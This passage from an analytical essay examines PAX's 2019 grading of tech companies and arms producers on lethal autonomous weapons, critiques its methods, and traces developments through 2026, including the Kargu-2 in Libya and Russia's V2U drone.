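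PAX drew no conclusions about how autonomous the companies' products were. Its grades combined how close a company was to the military, whether it answered PAX, and what policy it stated, so two companies could receive the same grade for very different reasons. PAX rated both Intel and the Canadian company AerialX as being of high concern. AerialX made the DroneBullet, a small drone that identifies, tracks and crashes into other drones, and was working on a version with a warhead that would circle in the air while looking for a target. PAX noted that the targeting system might work against other targets with a different target library. The evidence against Intel shows no such direct path to a weapon.

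PAX rated General Robotics as best practice even though the company sold what it called the first "inherently armed" tactical combat robot. A person controls this robot remotely, and the company's chief executive wanted a human to make the final decision to use lethal force. The rating is consistent with PAX's aim, since PAX was not asking companies to give up all military work. But it placed a maker of armed robots above Apple, for which PAX had found no military project, so the grades do not show which companies were more dangerous.

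The method probably also favoured companies whose military work was secret. PAX graded thirteen of the twenty American companies high concern, but only two of the nine Chinese ones. American contracts are relatively easy to find because the Pentagon announces the large ones. In China, as PAX had found a few months earlier, civilian and military research were hard to tell apart. PAX would have graded a Chinese supplier medium if it kept its military contracts secret and did not answer.

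PAX graded two Chinese companies, SenseTime and Yitu, as high concern because the police used their face recognition. It graded Megvii as medium concern, even though Megvii wanted to help police analyse vehicles and people and reportedly used a police photo database covering nearly every Chinese citizen.

### Headlines and norms

PAX announced the survey under the headline *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*. Agence France-Presse's story, which ran as South China Morning Post's *US tech giants ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’, study finds*, dropped the "may" and began by naming Amazon, Microsoft and Intel among companies "putting the world at risk through killer robot development". PAX had shown that the three companies did military work and that they had not explained where they would stop, but it had not shown that any of them was developing killer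 robots.

PAX was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In the press release, Slijper asked why Microsoft and Amazon were "not denying" that they were developing these weapons, which encouraged readers to treat silence as an admission. A company may also stay silent because its contracts are confidential or because it doesn't answer campaign groups' questionnaires. A line under the headline said that Google and IBM "aren't building" such weapons while Amazon and Microsoft "won't say". This was accurate for Amazon and Microsoft, but for Google and IBM, PAX was relying on the companies' word.

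The grades could confuse even specialists. Klare wrote in *Arms Control Today* that the medium-concern group included companies that did military work and refused to answer PAX's questions, but that was the description of high concern.

PAX defended the survey by arguing that companies should say publicly what they will refuse to do. Daan Kayser, who led its work on autonomous weapons, called clear public policies "an essential strategy" to keep companies' technology out of these weapons. PAX said the best-practice companies were already putting norms into effect, and that others could and must do the same. It wanted companies to allow open discussion among employees and to adopt the safeguards it later recommended to universities, such as ethics committees and contract clauses. Klare added that, without an international agreement, more of the burden falls on company executives.

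A published promise gives employees, customers and journalists something to hold a company to, and if enough companies make the same promise, it becomes harder for the rest to refuse. That is a good reason to ask companies for policies, but a weaker reason to grade them on those policies before anyone has tested them. PAX could not tell from its survey whether a policy would survive a large contract or a change of management.

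Some company leaders doubted that the industry should set its own limits. The founder of SparkCognition, an American AI company that PAX rated of high concern, thought restrictions on autonomous weapons would stifle progress. Alex Caccia, the chief executive of Animal Dynamics, called it futile to try to halt the technical development of autonomy but wanted governments to legislate urgently against harmful uses. His company had one of the better policies in the survey, but he did not think company policies were enough.

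### The same companies in 2026

PAX returned to the subject in a June 2026 report with Privacy International. The two organisations said that Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook, had rewritten their policies to allow more military work.

On 4 February 2025, Google published new AI principles that no longer list applications it will not pursue, which removed its promise about weapons. Google now commits itself to appropriate human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the accompanying blog post, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

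But Google's big military contracts came before the new policy. *When algorithms go to war*, PAX's summary of the 2026 report, lists a nine billion dollar Pentagon cloud contract that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won in 2022. It replaced JEDI, which the Pentagon had cancelled. Google and Amazon also supply cloud services to the Israeli government and armed forces under Project Nimbus, a 1.2 billion dollar contract from 2021. Google's 2018 promise did not prevent any of this, because causing injury is not the principal purpose of general cloud services. Under the 2019 rule, Google could therefore have kept its best-practice grade in 2022 while holding the successor to JEDI, even though JEDI had counted against Amazon and Microsoft. It would have lost that grade only in 2025.

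PAX rated Microsoft of high concern in 2019, but its 2026 report describes the company's policies as the best formulated among the tech giants. Microsoft still has a large military business. PAX cites a description of it as having a "footprint in all major military infrastructures" in Israel, and mentions its cooperation with Anduril and Palantir. Meta was of medium concern in 2019, when PAX knew of no military projects at the company, but it now works with Anduril and Palantir too.

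The grades for Anduril and Palantir have remained the most accurate. PAX describes the two companies as symbols of an American drive towards automated warfare with few constraints, and gives the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google left, as a leading example. Anduril now sells loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, and aircraft designed to fight alongside piloted ones. In 2019 both companies already worked mainly for governments and security agencies, so their grades were based on what they sold and not, like Google's, on a policy that the company could change.

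Privacy International claims in the key findings of its 2026 report, *When algorithms go to war*, that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". This is true of Google's promise about weapons, but not of companies in general. The same report describes how Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, insisted that the Pentagon not use its programs for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic from a programme to supply generative AI. Alphabet, OpenAI and SpaceX have contracts under the same programme, and PAX expects these to grow considerably.

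Anthropic's case shows that a company can keep a promise even if it loses a contract, but that its refusal achieves little if the customer can buy from competitors, as had already happened with Maven. Anthropic's conditions also did not rule out other military work, and PAX refers to reports that American forces used Claude in offensive operations in Venezuela and Iran. A company with such conditions could probably have earned the "best practice" grade in 2019, because the survey asked only about lethal autonomous weapons.

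PAX still wants companies to commit publicly not to contribute to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but it now also wants them to stop supplying any AI systems for the use of force until there are binding rules and effective safeguards. The new demand would cover software that suggests targets to a human commander. PAX and Privacy International also want investors to demand guarantees from the companies they finance. Investors could then put pressure on a company that withdraws its promise, a role that PAX's 2019 recommendations had left to employees and public opinion. But the companies with the largest military contracts are also among the most valuable in the world, and few investors can afford to avoid them.

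## How PAX graded fifty arms producers

PAX surveyed technology companies because they might unintentionally contribute to a killer robot. Arms producers intend to build weapons, so PAX instead wanted to know how much of the decision to attack they were leaving to the machine.

In *Slippery Slope*, Slijper argued that machines were taking over more functions, one at a time. He saw no great problem with aircraft that take off, land, navigate or refuel by themselves. But once a drone also identifies targets without a human decision, he wrote, it is only "a small step" to destroying them. Each added function looks modest, and a person may keep approving strikes as the functions accumulate, so an army could end up with a weapon that picks its own targets although nobody ever decided to remove the person.

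Some developers also described plans that could reduce the operator's role. Taranis, an experimental British combat drone from a team led by BAE Systems, would fly to a chosen area, identify a threat by itself and send the data home for a person to approve the attack. But The Times reported in 2016 that BAE was allowing for a future need to strike autonomously. Lockheed Martin spoke of "dialable autonomy", which lets an operator choose how much to leave to the aircraft. The Russian agency behind a ground robot called Marker said it expected "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator".

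### Loitering munitions

Slijper thought loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it, were the most likely to become killer robots. Israel and a few other countries had long dominated production, but by 2019 companies in Turkey, China, Russia, Poland, Taiwan and Australia were making them too. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes three of the weapons below, and STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes the Kargu.

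| Weapon | How it finds a target | What a person does after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Detects the signals of enemy radars | Nothing; it attacks the radar by itself |
| Harop | Shows an operator what its camera sees | Approves the attack and can abort it |
| Mini Harpy | Detects radar signals and has a camera | Approves or stops the attack, but IAI also offers a "fully autonomous" mode |
| Kargu | Has cameras and software that recognises targets | Approves or aborts the attack from a ground station |

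The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, is the most autonomous of IAI's three weapons, and the later Harop reintroduced a human operator. This is probably because the Harpy finds radars by their signal, whereas the Harop's camera shows everything on the ground and someone has to tell a tank from a tractor. IAI unveiled the Mini Harpy in 2019 and said that operators could stop an attack at any stage, but it did not explain the weapon's fully autonomous mode. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, thought that in this mode the weapon most likely attacks without human approval. If software can tell a tank from a tractor, a manufacturer can remove the operator again, for a much wider range of targets than radars.

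The Kargu is a quadcopter that weighs less than seven kilograms and can fly for half an hour. One ground station can control up to thirty flying together. Slijper quoted STM's claim that the Kargu could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of the target coordinates". Whoever enters the coordinates has chosen the place to attack, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Slijper also quoted *New Scientist*, which expected Turkey to become the first country to use drones that find, track and kill people without human intervention.

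STM was still working on face recognition for the Kargu when Slijper wrote, but PAX described the feature as finished in its press release, saying the drone "can select targets based on facial recognition".

### Tracking a target or choosing one

Most guided missiles use autonomy only to reach a target that a person has already picked. For example, a heat-seeking missile can follow a jet through a turn, but the pilot who fired the missile chose the jet. The Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile for attacking vehicles, can also select its target. According to the SIPRI description that Slijper relied on, the crew assigns the missile an area and a type of target, and the missile looks for something that matches. If the crew assigns it tanks and there are five in the area, the missile selects which one to hit.

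SIPRI called the Dual-Mode Brimstone the only guided munition in service that selected its own targets, and wrote that it had no human-in-the-loop mode. That is true of the missile's radar mode, but it also has a laser-guided mode, which Britain added for Afghanistan because British rules of engagement required a person to pick out the target. As with the Harop, a later version gave people more control.

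PAX was unclear about whether the Brimstone missile already counted as a killer robot. In *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (Global Issues, 2019), PAX used the missile as an example and then wrote that "right now these weapons are under human control". But PAX's definition concerns the selection of individual targets, and nobody selects the individual tank when the Brimstone is in radar mode.

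Choosing the area, the type of target and the moment of launch is plausibly enough human control over a missile that arrives soon after launch, when the crew still knows roughly what is in the area. This is much less plausible for a Harpy, which can circle for nine hours. The time between the human decision and the explosion may therefore matter as much as whether the human or the weapon picks the target.

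### Two questions and eleven replies

Slijper started with the companies that were in the top twenty of both SIPRI's ranking of arms producers and the one published by the trade publication Defense News. He added companies lower on those lists that were active in unmanned systems, then about a dozen smaller ones with relevant niche products. Sixteen of the fifty were American.

PAX asked each company whether it was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components for them. It also asked whether the company had a policy to keep its work out of such weapons and, if not, why not. PAX included its definition in the questionnaire but did not specify what makes human control meaningful, so each company could apply its own standard. Eleven companies replied and eight answered the questions. IAI and Elbit, another Israeli producer, replied but declined to answer.

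PAX graded four companies as best practice, 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. The four at the top were QinetiQ, Arquus, Milrem and Leonardo:

- **QinetiQ**, from Britain, had a policy from its ethics committee, with the main board's approval, that prohibits developing any system capable of firing without human intervention.
- **Arquus**, a French subsidiary of Volvo that makes armoured vehicles, wrote that weapons should always be under meaningful human control and that none could open fire autonomously.
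- **Milrem**, from Estonia, wrote that humans should always control weapon systems. Its own software only steered its unmanned vehicles around obstacles and could not aim anything.
- **Leonardo**, from Italy, denied working on lethal autonomous weapons or key components. It accepted that people must supervise and control autonomous systems, either in the loop or on the loop.

PAX found the other four answers less clear, although all four companies denied working on lethal autonomous weapons or key components. BAE Systems supported its customers' view that "there needs to be human input over the use of force". Slijper objected that "input" suggests a more distant and limited role than "control". He was right, since a person who enters a search area in the morning has provided input for an attack in the afternoon. A year earlier, BAE had made a much stronger commitment, telling the German group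 Facing Finance that there should always be a human in the loop for decisions to use lethal force.

Northrop Grumman added that it had no specific policy on the matter. The chief executive of the French company Thales had told journalists in January 2019 that it was "not that difficult to say no to killer robots". In its reply to PAX, Thales wrote more generally that humans would always remain in control of its AI and that it was preparing an ethics charter. ST Engineering, from Singapore, promised to obey the law and its country's treaties, which ruled out very little because no treaty banned these weapons.

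The clearest statement came from outside the survey, from the BDI, the main association of German industry. In early 2019 it wrote that a machine must not make the final decision to use a weapon against people, and it called on the German government to push for a binding ban. A ban would also bind competitors, so a company loses less by supporting one than by giving up a product alone. The BDI's position was narrower than PAX's because it concerned only weapons used against people. It also did not commit any particular company, and the survey lists no statement from Rheinmetall, the German arms producer in the sample.

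### What the grades can show

PAX's definitions of "best practice" and "medium concern" overlap. A company was best practice if its reply explained how it ensured human control, and of medium concern if it explained this and worked on relevant technology. All four best-practice companies worked on relevant technology, so they fit both definitions. The report's summary gives a better definition of best practice, which requires a clearly framed position or policy for keeping a human in the loop. Northrop Grumman does not fit the definition of medium concern, because it denied making killer robots without explaining how it kept people in control.

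Leonardo's best-practice grade is the hardest to defend. The company part-owned MBDA, which makes the Brimstone, and was a main partner in nEUROn, a French-led stealth combat drone. Slijper listed both next to Leonardo's name. In its reply, Leonardo also treated a person on the loop as sufficient, although PAX's rule required one in the loop. Slijper acknowledged that some best-practice companies might still make weapons with a certain level of autonomy. But he called the Brimstone one of the few munitions that select targets themselves, and he did not explain how Leonardo's policy applied to it.

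Milrem makes the THeMIS, a small tracked vehicle on which other companies mount their weapons. In 2019 two soldiers had to operate it, from no more than 100 metres away. Milrem could truthfully say that its own software did not aim, but that did not address what the mounted weapons could do. MBDA had announced a plan to put six Brimstone missiles on the vehicle, and those could choose which tanks to hit after launch. Milrem replied that it picked partners who shared its values, but PAX could not check this promise about other companies' weapons.

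Milrem has since been developing a much heavier vehicle, the Type-X, which can carry autocannons and anti-tank missiles and has an autonomous following mode. Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Autonomy in weapons systems* cites this as an example of a machine taking over the first step of targeting from a human.

A high grade is harder to interpret. PAX counted silence against a company, as it had in the technology survey, and only one of the sixteen American companies replied. PAX's emails to four large Chinese producers bounced. One of these producers, CASC, makes loitering munitions and had no contact form on its website. PAX still graded it as high concern, partly for failing to answer questions it had probably never received. In such cases the grade shows that a company made relevant weapons and that PAX found no public policy, but not that the company refused to set limits.

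The high-concern group also included companies with very different products, such as IAI and Boeing. IAI had a weapon that attacks radars by itself. Boeing's listed examples were an unmanned tanker aircraft, a surveillance craft and an unmanned submarine. Slijper thought the tanker could still develop into a weapon, but a buyer or investor who saw only the grades would not know how much the two companies' products differed.

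### A slope or a spread

To show that the industry was gradually moving toward more autonomous weapons, Slijper would have had to track weapons over time and find that people were doing less to operate them. He could not do this systematically. As in PAX's earlier reports, he drew no conclusions about how autonomous each product was, and the companies' labels are unreliable. Arms producers had used "autonomous" as a selling point for years. When the public debate began, many started to advertise a human in the loop, but the weapons themselves may not have changed.

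His evidence shows that partly autonomous weapons had spread to more companies and countries, and that they could search larger areas for longer. The evidence that people were losing control is weaker, and the Harop, the laser-guided Brimstone and the Drone 40 are evidence against it. The Drone 40 is a small Australian loitering munition that can recognise a T-72 tank by its radar profile and follow it, but its manufacturer said that the Australian defence ministry's strict rules always required a person in or on the loop.

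But a ministry can change its rules much faster than an engineer can design a new weapon. Once a drone can find and follow a tank by itself, little more than a rule stops it from attacking. Slijper's warning therefore reasonably describes what the technology makes possible, although he had not shown that armies were already doing it.

### The Kargu in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the civil war in Libya, where Turkey supported the government against Khalifa Haftar's forces. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the relevant passage. The experts wrote that during a government offensive that began in March 2020, combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" attacked Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. They said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity"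 with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The passage is less definite than many journalists suggested when they took it as the first time a machine had hunted people by itself. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit whom, and government forces were also using howitzers and rocket launchers. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the experts had not clearly said whether the weapons killed anyone. A Verge article that Rešlová also reprints reports "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but in the experts' text these words seem to refer to his air defence systems.

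A drone without a data link has not necessarily chosen its target, because a Kargu that flies to coordinates and explodes there needs no link. The word "find" suggests that the experts meant more than this, but they did not explain in the passage how the drones found anything.

STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that a human operator presses a button, according to EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir said that the armed forces' procedure for the final order ruled out such an attack. Both men had an obvious interest in denying it, and STM had advertised the Kargu's autonomy. But TurDef pointed out that the allegations came from people whose names the experts kept confidential.

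Independent specialists disagreed as well. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the experts had "heavily implied" that the Kargu used AI to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought it could have done so, but that nobody could tell whether it had. Kallenborn also explained why the question may never be answered: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." A treaty that required human approval for each attack would face the same problem, because inspectors would need the weapon's software and records to know whether anyone had approved a strike. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argued that states should settle the difficult questions of definition now because they would not get easier.

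### Smaller steps and larger decisions

Kayser wrote his December 2021 report, subtitled *10 examples that can inform thinking*, for Automated Decision Research in conjunction with PAX. He did not grade companies, and he was more careful than Slijper about what his examples showed. In most of the ten systems, a human still made the decision at the moment of attack, although many could be configured to work without one. He expected further steps towards more autonomy rather than a "watershed moment".

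His examples also show how a person can stay in the loop while each decision covers more of what the machines do. In the US Army's prototypes of robotic combat vehicles, one operator drove each vehicle and another controlled its weapons. The Army reportedly wanted a single operator to manage several vehicles and only give permission to fire. The Blowfish, a Chinese unmanned helicopter that can carry machine guns or mortar shells, needs a person's approval to attack. A group of them can then carry out the attack on its own.

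This argument is better than the one in *Slippery Slope* because it does not depend on anyone removing the person altogether. One can also test it by asking how many weapons an operator supervises or how long an approval remains valid. The Geneva draft of December 2025 directly addresses this kind of change with measures that would limit the duration, area and number of attacks.

By 2026, when PAX and Privacy International published their joint report, traditional arms producers such as Northrop Grumman were competing with technology companies such as Anduril. Northrop Grumman describes its Lumberjack attack drone as fully autonomous.

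That description does not necessarily conflict with Northrop Grumman's 2019 denial that it was developing weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. "Fully autonomous" may refer only to how the Lumberjack flies, and Slijper had already noticed that the company seemed to call everything unmanned "autonomous". The two statements would conflict in substance if the drone chose its own targets without human approval. Even then, the company could say that it had described only its work at the time. It had told PAX that it had no policy on the subject, so it had made no promise about later work.

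The war in Ukraine provides more direct evidence of autonomous targeting. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The agency said the drone uses AI to search for and select targets by itself, and that the software runs on a commercial computing module from the American company Nvidia. The agency had examined the drone's electronics, so its account is based on more than advertising. But the agency belongs to Russia's enemy, and its account does not show how often these drones attacked without an operator's approval.

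Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to want such a drone, because it can keep working after it loses its radio link. Slijper had mentioned this incentive in 2019, but he had warned mainly of a change that nobody would need to decide on. Engineers who build a drone to pick its targets when no operator can reach it, by contrast, have deliberately chosen to do without the operator.
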